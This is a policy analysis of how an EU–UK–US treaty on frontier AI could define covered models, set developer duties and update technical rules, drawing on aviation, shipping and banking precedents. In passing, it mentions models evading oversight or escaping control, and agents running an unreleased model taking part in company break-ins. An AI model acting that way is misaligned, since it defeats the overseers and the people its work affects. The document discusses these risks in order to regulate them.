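Some web pages wrongly state that the treaty is in force or that the UK has ratified it. CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention* wrongly describes individual member states as parties alongside the EU. The Dutch Treaty Database shows that the UK and the United States signed on 5 September 2024, and in mid-2026 it listed no ratification by either. A Council of Europe leaflet counts "all G7 members" among the signatories, but this is true only because the EU signed for France, Germany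 and Italy, which have not signed separately.

The American position is unclear. In 2024 a senior Biden administration official told the Financial Times that the United States saw "significant added value" in the Council of Europe's work on AI, according to Proto Thema. Biden left office without sending the treaty to the Senate. The Trump administration does not appear to have announced whether it will seek ratification or withdraw the US signature.

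The United States' treatment of the Council of Europe is not encouraging. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the country to leave 66 international organisations, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). The list in the Federal Register (2026) includes the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. The order followed a review of organisations and of treaties to which the United States was a party. That review may not have covered the Framework Convention, because the United States had only signed it. The United States could still end its interim duties as a signatory by sending a letter, as it did with the International Criminal Court.

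### What one developer would have to do

Suppose an American company called Northlight has trained a frontier model called Heron. The company's own tests show that Heron can guide a biology student through several difficult steps in growing a dangerous virus. Northlight wants to release the model in all three jurisdictions on the same day. Suppose also that the Framework Convention is in force and all three have ratified it.

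| Jurisdiction | How the government could comply | What Northlight would newly have to do |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Apply the AI Act, as it has declared | Nothing, because the AI Act already requires it to evaluate Heron and reduce severe risks |
| United Kingdom | Declare that existing regulators and voluntary testing by UK AISI are "other appropriate measures" | Nothing, unless Parliament passes a new law |
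| United States | Declare that the White House accord and voluntary testing by CAISI are "other appropriate measures" | Nothing, although state laws would still apply |

Northlight could refuse to show its virus results to UK AISI and CAISI and release Heron anyway. The British and American governments could still plausibly claim to have complied with the treaty, since the drafters expressly allowed voluntary measures.

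Government use of Heron would bring stronger duties. If the National Health Service used the model to decide which patients to treat first, the UK would have to manage the risks, keep records and give affected patients an effective way to complain. The United States would have the same duties if a Department of Veterans Affairs hospital used Heron this way. But the treaty would not apply if the American armed forces used Heron to plan operations. The hospital duties would protect patients from unfair or unreliable decisions, but they would not determine whether Northlight may sell a model that helps people grow viruses.

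Article 16 does not specify which tests Heron must undergo, what result would be too dangerous or who must see the findings, so the treaty lacks the specific requirements that make a safety standard. The drafters did not intend to include them, and the Council of Europe's explanatory report states that the treaty does not regulate AI technologies "as such" and does not create new human rights obligations.

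### Adding a protocol

A protocol is a further treaty attached to an existing one. The Framework Convention's preamble allows for "further instruments to address specific issues", and the Conference of the Parties can discuss supplements. The treaty's ordinary amendment procedure would be a poor way to add duties on frontier AI, because the Committee of Ministers must approve each amendment and every party must then accept it. The drafters intended that procedure for minor procedural and technical changes.

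An additional protocol would bind only the parties that chose to join it, so San Marino or Uruguay could stay out without stopping the others. To create a real safety standard, it would have to change three things:

1. It would remove the option of voluntary measures, so that every party had to place legal duties on frontier developers.
2. It would name the required tests, or a body that could set them, because "where appropriate" leaves too much to each government.
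3. It would apply to models before release, despite the treaty's exclusion of research.

The Framework Convention does not prevent this. Article 22 allows parties to give wider protection than the treaty requires, and the drafters had future binding agreements in mind as well as domestic law. National defence would be harder to include because the Council of Europe's statute excludes it, and a protocol cannot change the statute. Tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons could probably be presented as a public safety measure, but a clause on military models could not.

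### The cybercrime precedent

The United States has ratified a Council of Europe treaty before. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires its parties to criminalise acts such as hacking and to help one another gather electronic evidence. American officials helped write it, and the United States signed on 23 November 2001, the day it opened for signature. President George W. Bush sent it to the Senate in November 2003. The Senate consented on 3 August 2006, the United States ratified the treaty on 29 September, and it took effect for the country on 1 January 2007.

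The Budapest Convention had the same rule on entry into force as the Framework Convention. Albania, Croatia, Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania were the first five countries to ratify it, and it entered into force on 1 July 2004, a little over two and a half years after it opened for signature. To match that pace, the Framework Convention would have to enter into force in April 2027, so all the remaining ratifications would be needed by the end of December 2026. Britain ratified the Budapest Convention in May 2011, almost a decade after signing it.

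The United States attached six reservations when it ratified the treaty. Under one, it had to criminalise sexual images of children only as far as the US Constitution allows, because the Supreme Court had protected some images made without real children. Another used the treaty's federal clause, which let the country accept obligations consistent with the division of power between the federal government and the states. The Senate declared that existing federal law met the treaty's requirements on criminal law and procedure, so Congress did not have to pass a new statute.

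The Framework Convention has a similar federal clause, and its drafters cited the Budapest Convention as a precedent for it, but it allows no other reservation. Senators would therefore have less freedom to attach reservations than they had in 2006. The choice in Article 3 partly makes up for this, since it lets the United States join without placing new duties on companies. A frontier protocol would remove that choice and require a federal law that does not yet exist. The cybercrime precedent is good evidence that the Senate will accept a European treaty that matches American law, but only weak evidence that it would accept a treaty that changes American law.

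The Budapest Convention's protocols show the value and limits of this method. The first, opened for signature in 2003, requires parties to criminalise certain racist and xenophobic material online. The United States did not join it because the First Amendment protects much of that speech, but it remained free to join the main treaty. Negotiations on the second, which covers faster access to electronic evidence, began in September 2017. It opened for signature on 12 May 2022, and the United States signed that day. It needed five ratifications to enter into force, but by the end of 2023 only Serbia and Japan had ratified it. If negotiations on a frontier AI protocol began in January 2027 and took as long, it would open for signature in September 2031.

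### Building on the treaty or starting afresh

Supporters of a protocol could start from a text that all three have signed and the EU has ratified. Canada and Japan have signed it too, so a protocol could include them without a separate recruitment campaign. The Council of Europe would supply a secretariat. A link to human rights might also reassure people who fear that governments will use AI safety as an excuse for surveillance or censorship.

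But the link could make American ratification harder. The Budapest protocols are open only to states that have joined the main treaty or do so at the same time. If a frontier protocol had the same rule, a president would need approval for a broad treaty on human rights and democracy to join a narrow agreement on dangerous models. Senators who supported virus tests might oppose the main treaty's duties on equality. The drafters could open the protocol to states outside the treaty, but they would then lose much of the benefit of attaching it.

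The Council of Europe's procedures are another obstacle. The Committee of Ministers would normally adopt the text, and neither the United States nor the EU has a vote there, although the EU's member states do. The treaty also requires parties outside the Council of Europe to help pay for the Conference of the Parties, so the United States would have to contribute even under a government that objected to funding international bodies. Bringing in China would not be easy either, because a state that did not help negotiate the treaty can join only by invitation and with the agreement of every existing party.

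For a treaty among the three, a new agreement looks better than a protocol to the Framework Convention. They could keep it short, limit it to frontier models, set their own voting rules and let the United States choose how to approve it. The Convention could continue alongside it, since Article 22 allows stricter rules. A protocol would make more sense if the United States declined to take part, because Britain, the EU, Canada and Japan have already signed the Convention and could use it to agree on testing duties for any model sold in their markets.

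## Which models would be covered and what developers would have to do

A new agreement would have to define the models it covers before it could set any duties. The EU, California and New York all start from training compute, but the California and New York thresholds are ten times the EU's.

### The thresholds in current law

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than expected for that amount of computation, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold, for example because it is unusually capable or has very many users, and it can change the threshold without a new Act.

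California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Any company that trains one must publish a basic report when it releases the model and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only if the company and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds.

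A developer's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A start-up could raise $3 billion and train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations before it has sold anything. California would not require a safety framework from it, because it would have no revenue. The EU has no revenue test, so the start-up would have the full duties there. If negotiators want to exempt small companies, a test based on training spending would at least cover this start-up.

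Developers and regulators often estimate training compute with a simple formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

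6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is nearly twice the EU's threshold but less than a fifth of California's. The developer would have to evaluate the model for systemic risk before selling it in the EU, but SB 53 would not apply to it in California. A model of the same size would need about 83 trillion training tokens to exceed California's threshold. The formula covers only the main training run, while both laws also count later training.

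### Why compute misleads

Training compute has advantages as a legal test because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and large training runs leave evidence in chip purchases and electricity bills. But compute is an indirect measure of what a model can do, and the relation between the two keeps changing.

Developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2029. It would be just as dangerous, but California's law would no longer cover it. A commenter quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from more efficient use of computation.

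A training threshold also doesn't count the computation that a model uses after release. AI agents can work on a problem for minutes or for days. The AI Security Institute found that when testers let agents use more computation, the agents solved harder tasks and the rate of progress at the frontier appeared different. Two models on the same side of the threshold can therefore differ greatly in what they can do for a user who can pay for more computation.

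### The perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a different measure, progress at predicting text. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict a very large body of text, so developers should compare their progress at this and use it to inform shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, with lower values indicating better prediction. At each token, the tester records the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities is the "loss", and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, its loss would be about 0.92 and its perplexity about 2.5, equivalent on average to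 choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure of about 0.99 for the loss of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss had fallen to about 0.76. If the loss is measured with natural logarithms, perplexity fell from roughly 2.7 to 2.1, so a small change in the score can accompany a very large change in ability.

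Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would promise not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Each limit would therefore be a cap that lifts once developers meet a standard.

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Loss describes a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers or completed tasks. According to The Rupture Brief, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same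 loss, near 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. A limit based on loss alone would treat the two models almost the same.

Kaplan also worries that developers who could not improve pretraining under such a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. A treaty that used loss as its only limit could therefore make development riskier.

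The two companies' figures are not comparable either, because each measures loss on its own private code. A public testing body could test everyone's models on the same secret set of texts, but it would also have to correct for how each model divides text into tokens. For example, a model with a loss of 0.8 per three-byte token has a loss of 0.27 per byte. It predicts text less well than a model with a loss of 1.0 per four-byte token, which has a loss of 0.25 per byte. This correction is easy, but getting the raw model from the developer before later training is harder, since no treaty or American federal law gives a public body that right.

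Perplexity may still be useful alongside other evidence, and Mowshowitz considers it a good candidate for one of the measures. The sensible arrangement for a treaty is to cover models automatically at 10²⁶ FLOP and let the parties add a model trained with less compute if tests show that it has comparable abilities. The EU could keep its lower threshold in its own law. The power to add models matters more as methods improve, but the FRONTIER Act, the House bill, would need to be amended to allow it because the bill lets officials raise its threshold but not lower it.

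### Secret criteria and open models

The United States has no public threshold of this kind at federal level. Under the executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", and the tests behind the decision can be classified. In August the administration showed a more detailed framework to a few companies but did not plan to publish it. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either term (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

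The parties would have to publish the rule that decides which models must be tested, even though secrecy might stop a developer from adjusting a model to stay just outside it. If the rule were secret, the EU and the UK could not tell whether the United States was applying the treaty to every model it should. The parties could still keep individual test questions secret.

The August framework also appears to leave out open-weight models. Anyone who downloads a model's weights, which are its trained parameters, can run the model and remove its safeguards. The AI Act relaxes some duties for open models, but not for those with systemic risk. A treaty should follow the EU because a company can switch off a closed model after discovering a danger, as Anthropic did within hours in June, but cannot recall copies of an open one. Exempting open models would also weaken attempts to apply the rules to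 Chinese developers that sell or publish models in the three markets, since many of their best models are open.

### Models that stay inside the company

Most rules start to apply when a company releases a model, but developers use their newest models internally first, often to help build the next ones. Agents running an unreleased model took part in the break-ins that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. A model with access to a company's own code and computers could do serious harm even if the company never releases it.

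The largest gap in the EU's rules concerns internal use. The AI Act's preamble leaves out models used purely for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. California's law already partly fills this gap. It requires large developers to address the risks of internal use in their safety frameworks, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments, normally every three months.

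The British debate is moving the same way. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the protection against AI risks, including gaps in controls on internal use, training and containment, and the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible releases.

Negotiators would need to decide when duties on internal use begin. The start of training is too early to test a finished model, and release is too late to cover internal use that comes before it. One workable trigger would be the first time a developer lets a covered model act on company systems without a person approving each step. The developer would have to complete an initial risk assessment by then and update it as the model gained more access.

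Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers then track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of agents, and how the company divides its computing power. A treaty could require developers to report these figures without setting a maximum for any of them. The figures would give governments earlier warning than a report delivered on release day.

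### Military use

The AI Act and the Framework Convention both exclude purely military systems. California's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes the lawful activity of the federal government. A treaty regulating military uses of AI would probably fail, since none of the three parties would let foreign officials examine its weapons.

However, exempting every model with a military customer would be too broad, because armed forces buy models that companies also sell to the public. According to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 to bring commercial AI into military and intelligence work. The treaty could cover the commercial model and exempt a version that the developer adapted solely for defence. If a developer trained a model only for a defence ministry, the developer's duties would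 begin when it offered the model to anyone else. This would leave a gap, because a purely military model could also escape control.

### The duties that exist now

Six sets of rules or practices now apply to frontier developers in the three jurisdictions. The EU's AI Act states its duties briefly, and a 2025 code of practice explains how to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign when the code was published. The code's safety chapter lists four risks to examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

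California and New York rely mostly on disclosure. Each developer writes its own safety framework on topics the law sets, and the state can punish the developer for not following it. New York assigns supervision to an office in its Department of Financial Services.

The White House accord contains four sets of commitments under the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing them. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that, besides the deadlines for auditors and internal standards, each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027.

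UK AISI had tested over 30 models by April 2026. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release.

| Duty | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | US order, June 2026 | White House accord | UK AISI testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Before release and throughout the model's life | Under the developer's own framework, including internal use | Much as in California | Officials assess models that developers submit | Controls to monitor capabilities and alignment | UK AISI assesses models that developers share |
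| Safety framework | Code requires one and sets its contents | Large developers must write and follow one | Large developers must write and follow one | No duty | Minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | No duty |
| Outside testing | Code requires it, with exceptions | Developer must disclose any use of outside assessors | Much as in California | Voluntary, for up to 30 days before release | Hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 | Voluntary |
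| Model security | Act requires protection against theft and attack | Framework must cover the security of unreleased weights | Much as in California | Secure storage during government review | Controls on models' access to outside systems | Advice on safeguards |
| Publication | Code requires summaries where they help to reduce risk | Framework and a report on each new model | Much as in California | August framework unpublished | Plan for internal controls by 31 December 2026 | UK AISI publishes some findings |
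| Whistleblowers | EU law protects them; code forbids retaliation | Protection for safety staff and an anonymous channel | No special rule; general labour law applies | No duty announced | No duty announced | No duty |
| Legal force | Act binds; code is a voluntary way to comply | Binding state law | Binding state law from January 2027 | Binds officials, not developers | "Morally binding" | None |

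Outside review means different things in the EU code and the White House accord. Under the EU code, an outside evaluator tests the model itself, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. Under the White House accord, a company chooses an auditor to monitor safety, and the published terms do not specify how much access the auditor will have. An auditor could check that a company held its scheduled meetings without testing whether its model can help someone make a virus.

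### A common core

The table suggests a set of duties that the three could accept without inventing much. Each party would require the developer of a covered model to do the following:

1. Write a safety framework that meets agreed minimum contents, follow it and explain any important change to a public authority.
2. Assess the model before release, and after any major change, for serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks and for loss of control.
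3. Protect the weights of released and unreleased models against theft.
4. Publish a summary of the framework and the assessments, with room to withhold details that would help an attacker.
5. Let employees report serious dangers to the authority without punishment.

The same list would include a duty to report serious incidents. The EU already has most of these duties in law. Congress would have to put them into a federal statute, but it could take much of the wording from California. The larger American developers already have to meet these duties there or in Europe. The FRONTIER Act would supply part of the structure. Britain would need to pass its first frontier AI law.

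Britain's stated policy leaves some room for regulating frontier models directly. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces an answer in which the AI minister said regulators should control "the vast majority" of AI systems at the point of use. Frontier models are a reasonable exception, because a hospital regulator can judge a diagnostic tool this way but not whether the general model underneath it helps someone attack a power station.

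The parties would also need a shared definition of severe risk. California's law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident, such as one involving a weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The EU's definition of systemic risk also includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. Manipulation would be the hardest risk to agree on, because American courts might treat limits on a model's attempts to persuade people as limits on free speech. The treaty could use a definition close to California's and let the EU require more within its own borders.

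Developers would benefit from a common core of requirements even if some differences remained. CEPA, an American think tank, warns that companies could face overlapping evaluations if every government develops its own standards. A single framework document accepted by all three authorities would remove much of the duplicated work. It would also let the authorities compare companies' answers, which is very hard while each company chooses its own headings.

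### The real disagreements

None of the six requires government approval before release. In the EU, a developer must send the AI Office a report on a model by the time the model goes on the market, and the Commission can later ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Amodei wants government to have the power to block releases, and the Commons committee lists the lack of a "power to stop" among the gaps it found. But Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, has criticized even the voluntary American review as a "de facto licensing regime", according to Nolan.

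The United States and the EU might both accept a duty to give notice. Developers would have to give a public testing body the model and their own test results 30 days before release. The release would go ahead unless a government stopped it under its own law. This would make the American invitation an obligation and let the EU see models earlier than its code does, without giving either a veto over the other's companies. The United States could still adopt Amodei's stronger power later.

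Thirty days' notice would come too late for some dangers. The administration reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. That makes the test more realistic, but a developer that has spent months on training will be reluctant to start again. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development, so the 30-day notice would have to supplement the earlier assessment of internal use.

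Access for outside evaluators is a more practical conflict. The AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model to evaluate it, but UK AISI and CAISI have no such power. Anthropic has promised to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk staff. The American framework proposal would require developers to admit such examiners, as large banks and nuclear plants must.

Outside evaluators may not be able to publish all the evidence behind their findings. METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR was free to state its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR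 could disclose that it had accepted redactions and indicate which findings relied on the redacted evidence.

Anthropic's concern was reasonable, since publishing a better training method could speed up the progress people are worried about. But readers cannot check a conclusion without its evidence. A treaty could require evaluators to give the full report to a public authority in confidence and publish a shorter one. Many American companies would accept an authority in Washington more easily than one in Brussels that might share the report with 27 governments. The developer's home authority could keep the full report, while the treaty partners would be entitled to see its findings and question the evaluators. That would protect trade secrets, but it would require a competent home authority with legal powers, which neither the United States nor Britain has yet.

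There is also a dispute over which part of government should be in charge. Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told Fortune that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency", but the June order gives the key decision on coverage to an intelligence agency. Intelligence staff know more about some threats, but the Commission has no power over national intelligence services and would find it hard to exchange results with the NSA. The treaty would work better if each party named a civilian contact that could consult its intelligence services privately.

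### Is the science ready for binding rules?

Some critics doubt that anyone knows enough to write these rules. Their best evidence is a letter about the speed of AI development that the AI Security Institute (2026), which takes the risks seriously, sent to the prime minister on 29 November. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the letter, in which the institute found "significant limitations" in current safety techniques and "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". A law that requires these techniques could give false comfort if they don't work, and could lock in methods that researchers should replace.

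Whether a model passes a safety test can depend on how many attempts the tester allows. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 2% of independent attempts. A tester who allows ten attempts will see at least one success about 18% of the time, while one who allows a hundred will see at least one about 87% of the time. If the treaty prohibited the release of any model that completed the task, this model would usually pass the ten-attempt test and fail the hundred-attempt test. Governments would then argue over the number of attempts, even though the treaty was meant to settle what was safe.

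Even close access does not remove the uncertainty. Much of the evidence METR examined had several plausible interpretations, and neither its staff nor Anthropic's were sure how to put it together. The American framework proposal acknowledges that AI has "no common measuring stick" and calls for federal agencies to publish a scale of hazard levels within six months, modelled on those for nuclear sites and laboratories that handle pathogens. The nuclear and laboratory scales rest on decades of experience with known materials. An AI hazard scale written in six months would be a useful first draft but a poor basis for deciding automatically which models a company may sell.

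This is a strong objection to fixed limits on test scores, and an even stronger one to a treaty that promised safety. It has much less force against process duties, which specify the work a developer must do and the records it must keep, but not the result. A developer can test whether its model helps with hacking, record how many attempts it allowed, explain why it considers the result acceptable and show all this to an independent examiner. Even with imperfect tests, the examiner could discover that a company ran none, or that it ignored a warning its own framework required it to act on. Such records would also help researchers build better tests.

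A developer could meet its process duties and still release a dangerous model, by writing an undemanding framework and following it. California's law has this weakness because it sets the topics a framework must cover but lets each company choose its own thresholds for catastrophic risk. A treaty could reduce the problem by requiring developers to give reasons for their thresholds and letting the authority order further tests when the reasons are weak. Developers and the authority could still misjudge the risk, but the decision would no longer rest with the company alone.

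The letter also weakens the case for waiting. The institute wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". It was "highly uncertain" about the warning that Burnham quoted to MPs, but if AI's abilities do outpace people's control, the science of testing may never catch up with the models unless developers have to share what they know. In October, however, the institute said that it was not seeking to mandate requirements but hoped to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards.

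That order makes sense for the details of a virus test or a limit on loss, because a mistake written into a treaty could take years to correct. It makes less sense for duties to assess a model, guard its weights and show the results to someone outside the company. California and the EU already impose most of these duties, which remain useful even when the tests are imperfect.

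## Who would write the technical rules and how they would be updated

Tests of frontier models go out of date faster than governments can ratify a treaty. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview in April 2026 to Mythos 5 by June and Mythos 5.1 by September, while the EU took 20 months to ratify the Framework Convention after signing it. If negotiators had written UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack into a treaty in 2025, a model would probably have completed it before the treaty took effect.

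Treaties in other fields keep the lasting duties in the main text and put the detail in technical annexes, which the parties can change without ratifying again. An article on frontier AI might read "each Party shall require developers to test covered models for loss of control as set out in Annex B". Annex B would specify the tests, the number of attempts and the form of the results.

This works only if the annexes are limited to technical matters. Lowering the compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP would change one digit but extend the rules to companies that the parties never agreed to cover, so the threshold should be as hard to change as the agreement's articles.

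### Aviation: a council votes and states report their differences

The Chicago Convention of 1944, the basic treaty of civil aviation, created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a United Nations agency with 193 member states. Under Article 37, member states promise to make their rules as uniform as practicable, and ICAO writes the standards. It manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices across the treaty's 19 annexes and six sets of procedures.

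At the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a proposed standard goes first to technical specialists. The Air Navigation Commission then collects comments, revises the text and sends the ICAO Council a recommendation with an assessment of its effects, as Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard* describes. The council has 36 elected member states and needs 24 votes to adopt a standard. Under Article 90 of the Chicago Convention, the standard takes effect after three months, or a longer period the council chooses, unless a majority of all ICAO member states disapproves. The process typically takes about two years from proposal to adoption.

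A state that cannot or will not follow a standard can stay in the system. Article 38 requires it to tell ICAO how its own rules differ, and to do so within 60 days if the council has amended a standard. ICAO then informs the other states. A government has a reason to keep these differences few, because other countries are obliged to accept its aircraft certificates only if its rules meet ICAO's minimum.

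Compliance is uneven. ICAO audits whether each government has the laws, inspectors and expertise to oversee aviation safety, according to Uniting Aviation's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge*. Aviación al Día reports that the average score was 69.8% in 2025, with persistent weaknesses in resolving known safety problems, keeping qualified staff and carrying out inspections. The score measures the ability to oversee airlines rather than compliance with each standard, but a government without inspectors can hardly know whether its airlines comply.

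Timing is also a problem. The United States' paper *Optimizing Development of ICAO Standards and Associated Procedures for Effective Implementation* criticizes the fixed starting date in every standard, which ICAO can move only by amending the standard again. This has led to a series of delays, each negotiated separately.

The duty to report differences would suit a frontier AI treaty. If the United States stopped requiring a test, the EU and the UK would hear about it within weeks. But ICAO can tolerate a few departures from its standards among 193 states, while in a three-party treaty an American departure from a rule would free most frontier developers from it.

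### Shipping: silence counts as consent

Governments wrote the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) after the *Titanic* sank in 1912. Under the 1960 version, an amendment took effect only after two thirds of the parties had formally accepted it, so governments could block a change by doing nothing. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted amendments to that version six times between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect, according to IMO's *Conventions*.

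The 1974 version of SOLAS introduced "tacit acceptance", which treats a government as accepting an amendment unless it objects. The IMO's safety committee, where every party to the treaty can vote, adopts an amendment by a two-thirds majority of those voting. Governments then normally have two years to object, and never less than one. The amendment fails only if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months after the objection period ends. Changes to the treaty's articles and to the general provisions in the first chapter of its annex still need formal acceptance by two thirds of the parties.

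In May 2014, for example, the committee amended its rules on life-saving equipment. Governments had until 1 July 2015 to object, and the change took effect on 1 January 2016 (UK government, 2020). That fits the 18 to 24 months that IMO says is usual.

A government that objects in time to a SOLAS amendment is not bound by it even if it passes, and one that needs longer can postpone its own compliance for a year. Because frequent changes burdened shipowners and national authorities, the IMO now normally lets SOLAS amendments take effect only once every four years, with exceptions for urgent ones.

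The IMO cannot enforce its conventions. Each government inspects and punishes the ships that fly its flag, and port inspectors can stop a foreign ship from sailing if it is clearly unsafe. In recent years, inspectors in Europe and the North Atlantic have detained roughly 4% of the ships they examined. That figure covers several conventions, and inspectors focus on ships they already suspect, so it is only a rough guide to compliance with SOLAS.

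### Banking: agreement first, law later

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which central banks founded in 1974, works without a treaty. Its members agree on standards by consensus and then enact them at home, since the standards themselves have no legal force. Basel III, the rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, mainly governs how much capital banks need to absorb losses. The committee settled most of the final part of Basel III in December 2017 and eventually set 1 January 2023 as the starting date.

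According to the Basel Committee, by the end of September 2025 the new rules on losses from lending were in force in around 80% of member jurisdictions, and the rules on losses from trading were in force in nearly 40%. A member that dislikes a standard can enact it late, enact a weaker version or leave it out.

The United States and the EU have both fallen short of the Basel Committee's banking standards. In December 2014 the committee found the EU "materially non-compliant" and the United States "largely compliant", while every other jurisdiction it had reviewed was compliant, according to Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III*. The committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* report on the United States gave the top grade to seven of 13 parts of the rules, and its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* report on the EU gave it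 to eight of 14. Securitisation, the bundling of loans for sale to investors, was one of the two lowest-graded parts in the American report. The Basel rules on it relied on credit ratings, which Congress had told American regulators not to use.

The final part of Basel III has gone worse. American regulators proposed rules in 2023 and withdrew them in March 2026 in favour of a new plan (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). Together with a related change for the biggest banks, the new plan would slightly reduce the capital that large banks need (Roland, *US Fed's Bowman says Basel III, G-SIB proposals will decrease bank capital*, 2026). It also set no starting date, which left banks unsure when to prepare (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026). On 1 December, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision told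 Congress to expect a final vote this month (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026), which would be nine years after the committee agreed the standards.

The EU cited such delays as a reason to soften its own rules. It had enacted the rest of Basel III by January 2025 but put off the market-risk rules for two years. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* announced three years of relief from January 2027, unless the European Parliament or the Council objected. The rules would then apply, but according to the banks' trade association, AFME (2026), the relief includes a multiplier that cancels any rise in the capital required for market risk until the end of 2029.

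This is the prisoner's dilemma that a treaty is meant to solve. Still, Basel is good evidence that expert bodies can achieve a lot without legal force, since most members enacted most of the package. But some of the longest delays came from the largest markets, and all three parties to an AI agreement would be large markets.

### One new test under the three procedures

Suppose researchers in January 2027 propose a test of autonomous AI research. The tester gives a model a fixed amount of computation and one week to find a better way to train a small model without human help, then compares the result with what skilled researchers achieve. Suppose also that drafting takes a year under the shipping and Basel procedures. ICAO's council normally adopts standards in March and allows about four months for disapproval, according to imibo's *ICAO Amendment Process*, and standards often start to apply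 that November.

| | Aviation procedure | Shipping procedure | Basel procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | March 2029, by two thirds of a council | January 2028, by two thirds of the governments voting | January 2028, by consensus |
| Time to object | Four months | One year | None |
| Test becomes compulsory | November 2029 | July 2029 at the earliest; January 2032 on the four-year cycle | When each party enacts it; in the United States, January 2037 at the pace of Basel III |
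| What a reluctant party can do | Report a difference | Object, and stay outside the change | Not enact it |

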